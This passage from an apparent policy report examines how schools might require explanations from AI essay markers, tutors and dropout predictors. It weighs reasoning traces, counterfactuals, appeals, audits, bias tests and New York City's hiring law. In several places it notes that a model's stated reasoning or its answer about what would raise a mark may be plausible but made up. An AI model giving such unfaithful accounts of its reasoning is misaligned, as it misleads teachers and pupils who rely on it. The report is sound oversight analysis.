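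Teachers also have their own ideas about which reasons they need to read. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, Keulemans, Meller and colleagues showed a prototype essay marker to seven university teaching assistants. Three liked it for marking language and referencing, where one said you could "almost blindly accept it". They kept this view after learning that the system agreed with human markers less on language than on content. Four of the seven complained that there was too much to read, although each explanation was short.

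### Two ways to make teachers look harder

One of those assistants suggested that the teacher mark first and see the AI mark afterwards. Research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, supports this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI system's, whether or not this made them more accurate. The effect was stronger under time pressure. If teachers respond similarly, one who would have given our pupil 15 might settle on 13 after seeing the AI's 11.

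If the teacher marks the essay before seeing the model's 11, the district at least has a record of the teacher's 15 and can see the four-mark difference. It would not learn this if the teacher saw the 11 first. But marking first takes as long as marking by hand, so the district could do it only for a sample of essays or for appeals.

A cheaper measure is to ask people for a written reason before they accept an AI suggestion. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal and got eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four contained a deliberate flaw, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion adopted 65% of the flawed ones. Students who also had to justify each decision adopted 41% of the flawed ones and just as many of the sound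 ones.

This is the clearest improvement in any of these experiments, and it came from the reader's reasoning rather than the model's. Two in five flawed suggestions still got through, and many of the justifications were superficial. Tao and colleagues studied students revising their own work, whereas teachers justifying hundreds of marks might soon start typing "agree". The district could make that harder by asking teachers for the passage that best supports each mark. It could test this on a few hundred essays with planted wrong marks before adopting it. If the AI Act's duty of human oversight applied to the marker, the trial would also show whether that oversight worked in practice.

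### What a pupil can change or contest

Unlike teachers, pupils can't correct a mark themselves. They can improve their next piece of work or ask someone to look at the mark again.

General information about the system does little for either purpose. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) gave 81 university students an account of how an AI marker worked, including its accuracy on each question, and told 74 others only that AI would mark their answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the marker's accuracy at 0.90 and the others at 0.59, but the informed students were no more willing to let it mark a test that counted. The experiment did not measure whether they noticed more wrong marks, and a pupil told that the marker is about as accurate as a person may be less inclined to question it.

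Pupils question AI marks without any encouragement. Teachers in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reported that pupils examined the feedback for fairness and clarity and expected a teacher to confirm or correct it. But Orgill and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues in which students were less likely to suspect a mistake when the software had wrongly marked their answer as correct. A district that relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about marks that are too low, and pupils whose marks are too high may miss revision classes they need.

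A counterfactual explanation is more useful to a pupil, because it describes what would have led to a different result. For example, tutoring software might predict that a pupil will fail at dividing decimals. The method by Kim and colleagues might then show her that the prediction would have been different if she had correctly answered her earlier questions on decimal multiplication and whole-number division, so she would know to practise those two skills.

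To be useful to her, a counterfactual should change as little as possible, refer to skills rather than question numbers, and put the skills in a sensible order. It should also never require her to have given a wrong answer to a question she got right. When Kim and colleagues tested two older methods, half or more of the changes those methods produced broke this last rule. The tests used stored records, so they don't show whether pupils learn more from such advice. A counterfactual describes how the software would respond, which may not match how children learn decimals.

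For our pupil, a counterfactual could be "With a quotation to support your second argument, this essay would have received 13." To produce that sentence, the company should add a quotation, have the system mark both versions several times and compare the averages. If it only asks the model what would have raised the mark, the answer may be plausible but made up.

She can also use a counterfactual to contest the mark if it shows that the mark depended on something that should have been irrelevant. In the earlier example, her essay got 14 or 15 once the system no longer received her predicted mark. She needs no technical knowledge to see that this is unfair, and an appeal panel could repeat the test. A counterfactual is much less helpful to a teacher who is checking marks, because knowing that a quotation would have added two marks doesn't tell the teacher whether 11 was right.

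### When a tutor shows its full reasoning

A full-trace rule could defeat the purpose of an AI tutor. A language model helping with a fractions exercise will often solve it first to find the pupil's mistake. Its trace might read: "The answer is 5/8. She added the denominators again, so ask her to draw the two fractions." If the pupil can open the trace, she has the answer before drawing anything. OpenAI's guide to writing prompts has used tutoring as its example of when to hide a model's reasoning, for this reason.

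The trace may also contain material that isn't meant for a child to read. If a 12-year-old asks about a character's overdose in a novel, a careful model's reasoning may cover whether the question is really about the pupil, and what to leave out about drugs. Staff responsible for pupils' safety might want to read that, but the pupil shouldn't. Even ordinary traces can include blunt guesses about a child, such as "probably guessing" or "reads well below grade level".

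A school could screen the text first. *AIriskEval-edu Demo* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks explanations for factual errors, missing content, digressions, ideological bias and unsuitability for the pupil's level. It can use a small model that runs on a school's own computer, which keeps pupils' data there. On a scale where 0 is perfect, this model's average error was 0.001 for suitability and 0.057 for factual accuracy. Another model wrote the test explanations while imitating types of teacher, including a sarcastic one and one whose explanations were far too advanced, so the faults may have been easier to spot than real ones.

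Irigoyen and colleagues built the tool for short explanations, and a trace would be much harder to screen. Screening also undermines the reason for releasing a trace, because once software has removed the answers, the guesses about the pupil and the sensitive passages, the pupil gets little more than a reasoning summary. It makes more sense to give pupils an explanation written for them and let authorised staff see the full trace.

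Pupils would benefit more from access to the learner model, the tutor's record of what each pupil seems to know. Kieser and colleagues argue that pupils should be able to change it as well as see it. A pupil who learned long division at her last school could then correct a record that marks her as unable to do it, and the tutor could set a few questions to check.

### What an appeal panel can check

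Over-reliance should be less of a problem for an appeal panel than for a teacher with a pile of marks to approve, because the panel has more time per case and already has a reason to doubt the mark. However, none of the experiments above involved a real panel.

Detailed reasons have a clearer purpose in appeals than in routine checking. One teacher who tried the maths marker told Uma and colleagues, "If a parent appeals, I can point exactly where the mark came from". The teacher added that without that record, someone would have to mark the work again, which would make the AI mark pointless.

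Reasons also matter because two markers can agree on a mark and disagree about the rule behind it. When the same researchers watched five teachers mark a maths question, two of them took one mark off the same answer. The first did it because the units were missing, and the second because the answer was also in the wrong form. When they then saw an answer with the right units but the wrong form, the first teacher gave it full marks, and a senior teacher ruled that this was wrong. A panel that saw only the first pair of marks would have found that they agreed and missed an error that was bound to affect other pupils.

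For an appeal over our pupil's mark of 11, the record should therefore contain her essay, the mark scheme in force, the version of the model, and the marks for each criterion with the passages that supported them. It should also include anything else the system received about her, such as a predicted mark, and any change a teacher made. The panel can check each of these against a document. The panel should use the official mark scheme rather than the model's restatement of it, which may contain the error. The file can also include the reasoning trace, because it may suggest other things to check.

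To avoid anchoring, one panel member should first mark the essay without seeing the 11 or the reasons for it. If that member gives it 15, the pupil gets a corrected mark whatever the trace shows, and the panel can then read the trace to find out whether the same fault has affected other pupils. If the member gives it 11, the reasons for each criterion can help the panel explain the result to the pupil.

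### How many hours the reading takes

Suppose a trace is 800 words long and a teacher reads 240 words a minute, a normal speed for an adult. Reading one trace takes about 3.3 minutes, and reading 10,000 takes about 556 hours. Reading a 5% sample of 500 takes about 28 hours.

By comparison, marking a 640-word essay by hand might take a teacher five minutes, including reading time. That figure is illustrative, so a district should time its own teachers.

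| Task | Minutes per essay | Hours for 10,000 | Hours for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an 800-word trace | 3.3 | 556 | 28 |
| Mark the essay by hand | 5 | 833 | 42 |
| Read the essay, then an 800-word trace | 6 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Mark the essay by hand, then read an 800-word trace | 8.3 | 1,389 | 69 |
| Read a 2,250-word trace | 9.4 | 1,563 | 78 |

A teacher who reads only the traces can't tell whether they describe the essays correctly, and would miss the model's false claim that a quotation isn't in the play. Reading only the traces takes 277 fewer hours than marking by hand, but a teacher who also reads the essays spends longer than marking them by hand would take. The last row uses the longer traces from the cost estimate, which allowed only three minutes for each. Reading them all at a normal speed would cost about $78,000 at $50 an hour, instead of the estimated $25,000.

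A 5% sample is manageable and good at finding common faults. If a misreading of the mark scheme affected 100 of the 10,000 essays, a random sample of 500 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it affected only 10, the sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Even when the sample includes a faulty trace, the teacher still has to notice the fault.

The district could get more from the same 28 hours. In about 25 of them, teachers could mark 300 essays without seeing the AI marks. If 50 of their marks differed widely from the model's, reading those 50 traces would take just under three hours, and the teachers would know that each one was worth a close look. Or, if 200 pupils appealed, teachers could use the 28 hours to mark each pupil's essay afresh and then read its trace.

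## Comparing the requirement with other safeguards

If a district learns more from 28 hours of blind re-marking than from 28 hours of reading traces, a regulator might question whether to require inspectable reasoning. One possible reason to require it is that schools owe pupils an explanation whatever other safeguards they have. Another is that inspection catches some failures that other safeguards miss.

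### Whether schools owe pupils an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases such a right on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and challenge mistakes. This ability matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't easily leave. In one of her first examples, Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools in 2009 and introduced a model that scored teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

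The argument applies at least as well to pupils, since most children have to go to school, while a teacher can look for another job. The pupil who got 11 out of 20 needs to know what went wrong in this essay and what will earn marks in the next one.

However, Vredenburgh thinks institutions should explain their rules in general terms and give the main reasons for them, rather than explain each decision in detail, because detailed personal explanations for everyone would cost too much. She also wants people to have free expert help, such as a caseworker who explains why a welfare claim was refused and helps the claimant contest it. Children need this help more than adults do, and a school could ask a teacher who had no part in the marking to provide it. Her argument therefore supports published criteria, stated reasons and an adviser, but it doesn't establish a right to a reasoning trace.

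Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, doubt that self-advocacy can justify even a general right to explanation. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be checked. They argue that these demands conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria instead of setting them in advance. In schools, the strength of this objection depends on the task. A mark scheme sets out the criteria before anyone writes an essay, so it is fair to ask for reasons based on it. A dropout predictor relies on patterns learned from old records, so a short, checkable explanation may leave out much of what makes it accurate. Cordasco and Véliz accept that legality, fairness or trust can still justify an explanation in particular cases.

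Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to get or worse than some other way of protecting people. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right to one. A school regulator can still require explanations for the uses where such cases are most likely, without deciding whether everyone has a right to one.

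State schools and exam boards also have a duty to the wider public. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. An exam board has this kind of power when its grades determine who goes to university.

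*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people need a justification for a decision more than an account of what caused it. It compares this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to discover the judge's private motives. On this view, a teacher could justify our pupil's mark of 11 by going through her essay with the mark scheme, however the model arrived at the mark.

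The comparison works less well when several marks are defensible. Suppose good teachers could defend any mark from 11 to 15 for this essay. If a low predicted mark lowers our pupil's mark to 11 and a high one raises a classmate's mark for a similar essay to 15, a teacher could justify both marks and never notice the unfairness. Babic and colleagues make an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe, and a hidden predicted mark arguably should be treated the same way. They also accept that a justification may depend on how outcomes are distributed across a whole group, where this unfairness would show up.

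### Whether the requirement would be a double standard

Human markers can't fully explain their decisions either. An examiner who writes "lacks evidence" may have been reacting to untidy handwriting. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are and may therefore hold machines to an unrealistic standard.

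Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human minds are opaque in similar and stable ways, while AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. Schools know from long experience how human markers go wrong, but a new model may be unfair in ways nobody has thought to look for. Some of Hill's examples are about AI destroying humanity and have little relevance to essay marking, but the point about unfamiliar kinds of bias applies to schools.

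Scale is another difference. A harsh teacher might affect 30 pupils, but the district's model marks all 10,000, and a pupil cannot avoid it by changing class.

These are good reasons to check a model more often than a teacher, but they don't show that anyone should read its reasoning. Hill warns that plausible reasons can hide the real process. Testing every new version deals more directly with a system that changes quickly. Such testing isn't much of a double standard, because exam boards already check human examiners by including scripts whose marks have already been agreed in their batches.

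### Whether proven accuracy is enough

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should take priority over explanation in much of medicine. His reasons, according to Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), are that doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they work, and that a less accurate system can leave diseases undiagnosed. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain.

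The comparison with medicine is a strong argument for testing. People trust a medicine partly because it has gone through clinical trials and a regulator has approved it. School software rarely goes through anything similar. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* notes that US districts' usual purchasing processes rarely require a structured review of how a product performs for different groups. A supplier who argues that accuracy matters more than explanation should therefore expect to be asked for proof that its product is accurate.

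Accuracy is also harder to establish in schools than in medicine. A diagnosis can be checked against whether the patient has the disease, but an essay has no true mark apart from what good examiners would agree on. A dropout prediction can be compared with what the pupil later does, but the warning can change that outcome. If a flagged pupil gets help and graduates, a useful warning will look like a false alarm. Even an accurate mark doesn't tell a pupil how to improve if it comes without comments, whereas a patient may be happy with a cure that nobody can explain.

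Buijsman's main reply is that people can still make inaccurate decisions when they use an accurate system. In a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with its help and 55.5% without it, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. A 2022 study of 181 recruiters found the opposite problem, as those who had the more accurate of two systems did worse because they relied on it and made less effort.

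*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, a reply to London's side of the debate, adds that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. If teachers share that preference, a district could pay for an accurate marking system that its staff ignore.

Buijsman admits that standard explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions, and suggests giving the AI system a different role. For example, one health insurer uses software to approve straightforward claims, and its staff assess the rest without AI advice. When staff reject a claim, they can give the customer their own reasons, so nobody has to explain the software.

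The district could copy this by offering revision places to the 2,000 pupils with the lowest AI marks and having teachers mark the other 8,000 essays before refusing anyone a place. At five minutes an essay, that would take 667 hours, compared with 833 for marking everything by hand. This saves little time because most pupils don't get a place. The approach suits cheating checks better. If the software cleared 9,800 of 10,000 students, staff could investigate the other 200 using drafts and other evidence, without seeing the software's scores.

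### Testing for errors and bias before purchase

In outcome testing, the district compares the system's marks with teachers' marks on the same set of past essays. It looks at the average difference, the worst individual results and the results for each group.

*Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* (Knox, 2026) proposes barring any AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children from district contracts until it passes a bias test. As in the planted-cue test, an evaluator would compare the tool's responses to nearly identical pieces of work, but these would differ only in the pupil's name and signs of the pupil's background, such as speech patterns. Districts could add this test to the privacy check that most already run before buying software.

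Such pairs can reveal bias that a comparison with teachers' marks would miss. Knox cites a study in which an AI grader scored Black students' essays lower than Asian students' essays, reproducing a gap in the human scores. Someone who checked only whether the system agreed with human markers might have concluded that it was working well.

The result also depends on how many pairs the evaluator uses. As an illustration, suppose rewriting an essay in informal English lowers its mark by 0.3 on average, but the effect varies between essays with a standard deviation of 1.5 marks. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 0.4 marks either way, so the test could easily miss the penalty. With 400 pairs, the margin is about 0.15 marks, so the test would probably detect it. A rule that required only "a bias test" would let suppliers choose the smaller test. The evaluator must also decide beforehand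 whether the mark scheme allows any deduction for informal English.

The Federation of American Scientists wants states to require a wider review before a district buys a high-risk system. The district would record the system's error rates, its results for different groups, and who tested it, including any financial interest the tester has in the sale. Information about the tester matters because suppliers often know more about testing than the districts they sell to.

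The district can learn little about one pupil's mark, even from a good test. If it tests 400 essays and finds no badly wrong marks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 75 badly wrong marks among the 10,000.

### Impact assessments and audits

The Federation of American Scientists also recommends that districts publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they sign a contract for a high-risk system or switch it on. The assessment would cover the system's purpose, data, error rates and risks, who will respond if something goes wrong, and how families can appeal. Parents would get a summary of two or three pages, and regulators could ask for a technical appendix. The federation does not want districts to accept vague claims such as "tested for bias", and the assessment would have to disclose if nobody has tested the results for different groups. Suppliers would not have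 to reveal their proprietary algorithms.

The main benefit is that someone has to answer these questions before the system affects any pupils. An employee who lists the data the essay marker receives might notice that the upload form includes predicted marks. Someone else might realise that the district has no appeals process. But an assessment can cover only what people have tested or thought about, and a district that already wants the product may not look hard for reasons to reject it.

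An independent audit checks what the supplier and the district have claimed. The federation's model contract would give the district, the state or an independent evaluator access to performance and compliance documents. It would also provide a right to an independent audit and yearly performance updates. An auditor could rerun the supplier's tests on essays the supplier has never seen, and might find that the published accuracy figure came from unusually easy essays.

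An auditor may be able to tell from performance figures alone that a system undermarks one group, but may need access to the company's instructions to the model or a sample of reasoning traces to find the cause. Small districts may struggle to pay for an audit, so it makes sense for a state to commission one audit for all the districts that use the same product. A yearly audit can still come too late for pupils whose teachers have already used the marks.

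### Re-marking and appeals

Re-marking gives a pupil a new mark from a teacher who hasn't seen the old one, which none of the tests above provides. The district should decide beforehand how big a difference justifies changing the mark, since even two good teachers may disagree by a mark or two.

But a re-mark happens only if someone asks for it. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, an American job applicant whom several employers rejected after personality tests in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known how to use it. In schools, pupils with confident, well-informed parents will probably appeal more often, so an appeals process could help them more than other pupils.

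Reasons make it easier for pupils to recognise a mistake. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires its rationale as well as information about the system. A pupil who used four quotations and reads "no quotations" in the reasons for her mark can see at once that she has grounds to appeal. Vredenburgh similarly argues that an appeals process does little for people who don't know whether to use it, and that an explanation can't overturn a decision without such a process.

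The district could also re-mark a random sample, which would include pupils who would never complain.

### What a ban would and would not prevent

A ban is easier to understand than a testing programme, but recent school bans mostly address a different problem, pupils' own use of AI. New York City has imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade (about age 13 or 14). It began with the 2026–27 school year and covers around 600,000 children, according to *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026). The city is removing AI software that pupils use directly, though up to 50,000 high-school pupils can join pilot programmes. Norway banned generative AI in its primary schools in June. This year's restrictions in Los Angeles also concern pupils' own use.

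These rules don't determine how schools may use AI to judge pupils, because a marking system that only teachers use is not software for pupils, and a dropout predictor is not generative AI. Stan points out that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates AI used on pupils more than AI used by them. A city could sensibly regulate both kinds of use, or ban chatbots for young children while allowing their teachers to use an essay marker.

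Oklahoma's law is more relevant to marking. Knox reports that it bars any AI tool from becoming the primary basis for a grade or for deciding whether a pupil moves up a year. Like Ofqual's ban on AI as a sole marker, it still allows AI to advise a teacher, and a teacher who accepts every suggestion might formally comply.

The Federation of American Scientists wants states to ban or strictly limit some systems that judge pupils, including those that predict misconduct to justify punishment. Schools have disciplined Black pupils more than white pupils for similar behaviour, so a system that learns from past records may repeat the pattern. Banning these systems is better than explaining them more clearly, because a head teacher who understood exactly how a system made its prediction could still have no good reason to punish a child for something that hasn't happened. The federation would also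 restrict software that identifies weapons, after a security camera system in Baltimore County mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

The case for banning AI from practice marking is much weaker. With a ban, the district would have to mark every essay by hand or give pupils fewer practice marks, and human markers have biases too.

### How the safeguards handle four failures

Banning AI systems prevents them from causing the failures below, but the people who take over their work can still make similar mistakes. The table compares the other safeguards.

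| Safeguard | Wrong mark for one pupil | Bias against a group | Flawed formula | Secret change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before purchase | Usually misses it | Finds it if the test covers that group | Finds it if the test includes affected pupils | Misses it |
| Impact assessment | Sets out how to appeal | Shows whether anyone has tested for it | May raise the right question | Misses it unless someone updates the assessment |
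| Independent audit | Usually misses it | Finds it with enough data | Finds it with enough access | May find it at the next audit |
| Re-marking and appeal | Corrects it if someone asks | Misses it unless staff look for patterns | Corrects marks, but may not find the cause | May reveal it through a rise in corrected marks |
| Inspectable reasoning | Sometimes shows the mistake | Usually misses it | Shows it if people can read the rule | May show what changed |

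When one pupil gets a wrong mark, the best remedy is to re-mark the essay. A reasoning trace can also show what caused the error, such as the model's false claim about our pupil's quotation, which helps the district find other essays where the model made the same mistake.

For **bias against a group**, statistics should come first. Buijsman reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that people can identify bias from a system's results without explaining the system. Vredenburgh notes that US discrimination law works similarly, since a troubling pattern in an employer's hiring can oblige the employer to justify its methods. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat it as a warning sign if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If 30% of pupils from well-off families got revision places but only 21% of pupils from poor families did, the second rate would be 70%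 of the first, and the district should find out why.

An explanation is useful at that point, though a reasoning trace may not be the best kind. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, distinguishes six types, including one that covers the reasons for a decision and another that covers the data used to make it. If predicted marks were lowering poor pupils' results, a list of everything the model received would show that it had the predictions, even if no trace mentioned them.

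Inspection is most useful for catching a flawed formula. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm that was used to detect welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six, when they earned nothing. The algorithm would calculate their income as 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year and flag an overpayment. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without knowing exactly how the algorithm had handled their own case. Testing would also have exposed the flaw, but only if the testers had thought to include seasonal workers.

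A school could find similar flaws by reading the rules of an interpretable dropout model. A language model has no formula a teacher can read, but the marking company gives it written instructions. If those instructions deduct marks for spelling and the exam board's scheme does not, a teacher could spot the error in minutes by comparing the two documents. This check doesn't depend on whether the model describes its own reasoning faithfully.

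If the company **secretly changes the system**, the test before purchase no longer applies to the product in use. For example, the company might switch to a cheaper model in March without telling the district. The comments may read just as well as before, so teachers have no obvious reason to suspect a change. The Federation of American Scientists recommends continuous monitoring partly because AI systems change after schools start using them.

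The district could keep 200 old essays and submit them again every month. If one essay in five normally gets a mark or two more or less by chance, the average should vary by only about 0.1 between runs, so a fall of 0.5 would be a clear sign that something had changed. At the higher illustrative price used earlier, 200 traces of 3,000 tokens would cost $12. The district could then compare the March traces with February's and might find, for example, that the new model had started deducting marks for spelling.

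## Writing the requirement and checking compliance

Resubmitting old essays can reveal that a company has switched models, but the district can do little about the switch unless a law or contract sets out the company's obligations. A regulator or buyer could write those obligations in four broad ways.

### Four possible rules

A **full-trace rule** might read: "The supplier must provide the complete reasoning trace for every output of any AI system that a school uses with pupils." It suits bulk essay marking by a language model, if staff will search the traces for repeated mistakes. The most likely failure is that suppliers will produce text only to satisfy the rule. For example, a random forest that scores pupils' risk of dropping out produces no reasoning trace, so its supplier would have to stop selling it to schools or add a language model that writes a plausible story about each score.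 The rule would also exclude language models whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

An **interpretable-model rule** might read: "For admission, placement and dropout warnings, a school may use only a model whose whole calculation a trained member of staff can repeat by hand." This rule suits predictions from tables of attendance and grades. It describes a task instead of using the word "interpretable", which suppliers will probably stretch. A buyer can test compliance by giving two staff members the same pupil's record and checking whether both reach the system's score within, say, 15 minutes. A score can pass this test and still be unfair, as the Dutch students found.

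A **reasons-and-record rule** might read: "For each high-stakes decision, the school must give the pupil the main reasons, with evidence the pupil can check. It must keep a record that someone who took no part in the decision can use to review it." The rule suits final grades, course placement and cheating accusations, whatever type of software the school uses. The most likely failure is boilerplate reasons, such as "develop your argument further" repeated on 4,000 essays.

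A **documentation rule** might read: "Before purchase, the supplier must publish the system's purpose, training data, known limitations and measured error rates, and describe the tests behind those rates." This is enough for a lesson planner, and probably for a homework tutor that gives no grades. There is good evidence of what goes wrong with such rules. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 forms, each with 23 open questions, that suppliers had filled in for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. On training data, 22 of the 39 forms got the lowest score for disclosure, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 of the 39 gave no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number.

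The coalition publishes the forms in a searchable register, and suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw the form as a chance to stand out from competitors. Asked about performance, one supplier cited the time its product saves on writing reports. The researchers think the forms work better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. A documentation rule should therefore require a performance figure and a description of the test data, and treat a blank answer as a failure to comply.

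A regulator can apply different rules to different uses. The reasons-and-record rule needs the most careful drafting, because "high-stakes", "reasons" and "record" all leave room for evasion.

### How New York City's hiring law went wrong

New York City has already tried to make organisations publish evidence about their algorithms. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit in the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified.

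For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 30% of the weight and the interview 40% doesn't have to publish anything. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. A missing audit might mean a violation, an exemption or no software at all, a situation the study calls "null compliance."

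The audits that employers did publish were hard to find and harder to interpret. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them because the city kept no central list. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which could hide a problem.

Suppose, for example, that a school district gives revision places to 30% of well-off pupils and to 54 of 200 poor pupils, or 27%. The second rate is 90% of the first, above the 80% warning line that US regulators use. But the district has no income data for another 60 pupils. If all 60 were poor and none got a place, the rate for poor pupils would be 54 out of 260, or 21%, and the ratio would fall to 69%. When Gerchick and colleagues made the same worst-case assumption about the hiring audits, 70%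 of the ratios could have been below the line. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

Enforcement was weak too. The city relied on complaints, although job applicants rarely know what software has screened them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by New York's State Comptroller of the department's work up to June 2025. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the auditors phoned the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

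The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a new commissioner, more money and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. The law may work better than its first two years suggest, but it only requires employers to report bias. This law does not stop an employer from using a tool whose audit shows a large gap between groups.

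### Which uses to cover, and who may see the reasoning

A school rule that used New York's definition would let a placement committee avoid the requirement by recording that the teacher's opinion counted slightly more than the software's score. A safer clause could cover "any system whose output a person can see before deciding a pupil's grade, admission, course, extra support or punishment". That would include dropout scores and cheating flags, as well as the district's essay marker, because its marks determine who gets a revision place.

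Each school should also register every system that processes pupils' data, including any it considers exempt, for which it should add a sentence explaining why. A missing entry is then a breach in itself, so an inspector doesn't first need to work out whether the rule applied. Gerchick and colleagues recommend something similar for employers, who would have to register a valid audit before using a tool.

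Individual decisions need more levels of disclosure than the two that the Federation of American Scientists suggests for impact assessments:

- The public can read the product documentation and the test results.
- A pupil and her parents can see her reasons and everything the system received about her, but not the reasoning trace.
- An appeal panel can see the full record, including the trace if there is one.
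- An auditor can see a sample of traces and the company's instructions to the model, under a confidentiality agreement.

### Keeping evidence while deleting pupils' data

An appeal panel needs the record to still exist when a pupil complains, but the longer a company keeps 10,000 children's essays, the greater the chance that someone will steal or misuse them. The Federation of American Scientists cites a startup in Los Angeles that misused pupils' data while under contract to the school district. A reasoning trace may be more sensitive than the essay, since it may include speculation about the pupil.

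Employment rules tend to favour keeping records for a long time. A draft rule in Illinois would make employers keep records of their AI use for four years, according to Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Keeping records that long would be hard to justify for a practice essay used to decide who got six revision classes. The AFT's contract terms instead favour quick deletion.

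The contract can resolve much of the conflict by treating the company's copies and the district's copies separately. The company needs the essays only until it has returned the results. The district can keep whatever an appeal would require on its own systems for as long as an appeal is possible. The periods below are examples, and local law may set different ones.

| Material | Who keeps it | When to delete it |
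|---|---|---|
| Essay, mark, reasons, inputs and model version | District | 90 days after the pupil gets the result |
| Reasoning trace | District, with access for named staff only | 90 days after the pupil gets the result |
| All copies at the company and its subcontractors | Company | 7 days after the district confirms that its export works |
| Test results without pupils' names | District or ministry | 3 years after the product's last use |

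The 90 days should start when the pupil gets the result, because the system may have produced the mark months earlier. If she appeals, the district must keep her file until the appeal ends. The federation recommends certified deletion when a contract ends, but if the company deletes everything before the district has exported its records, pupils with open appeals lose their evidence.

This arrangement makes the district responsible for securing the traces, and a small district may be worse at that than the company. If nobody is going to read the traces, the district would do better not to collect them. The district also needs separate permission for the old essays it resubmits every month to detect model changes, because it keeps them after the appeal period ends and an essay can identify its writer even without a name.

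### What counts as an adequate reason

An adequate reason for an essay mark names a criterion in the mark scheme, points to a passage or something missing, and is true when someone checks it against the essay. "Your second argument has no quotation to support it" meets all three conditions, while "Develop your argument further" meets none.

A buyer can easily test for boilerplate by taking five essays on the same question, shuffling the comments and asking a teacher to match each comment to its essay. If she does no better than guessing over several sets, the comments aren't specific to the essays. A good result shows that the comments are specific enough for a pupil to dispute, but it doesn't prove that they explain the marks.

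Reasons for a dropout score need a different kind of check, because there is no essay to compare them with. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that suppliers attach a short card to each explanation, stating what the reader may and may not conclude from it. The paper's first example is an invented bank customer, aged 32, who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that she would have got one with a balance of $14,000. She plans to save for two years and apply again.

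Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. But a complicated model could approve her at $14,000 and reject her at $15,000, or reject her at $14,000 after her next birthday. The bank's explanation would then be correct but wouldn't help her.

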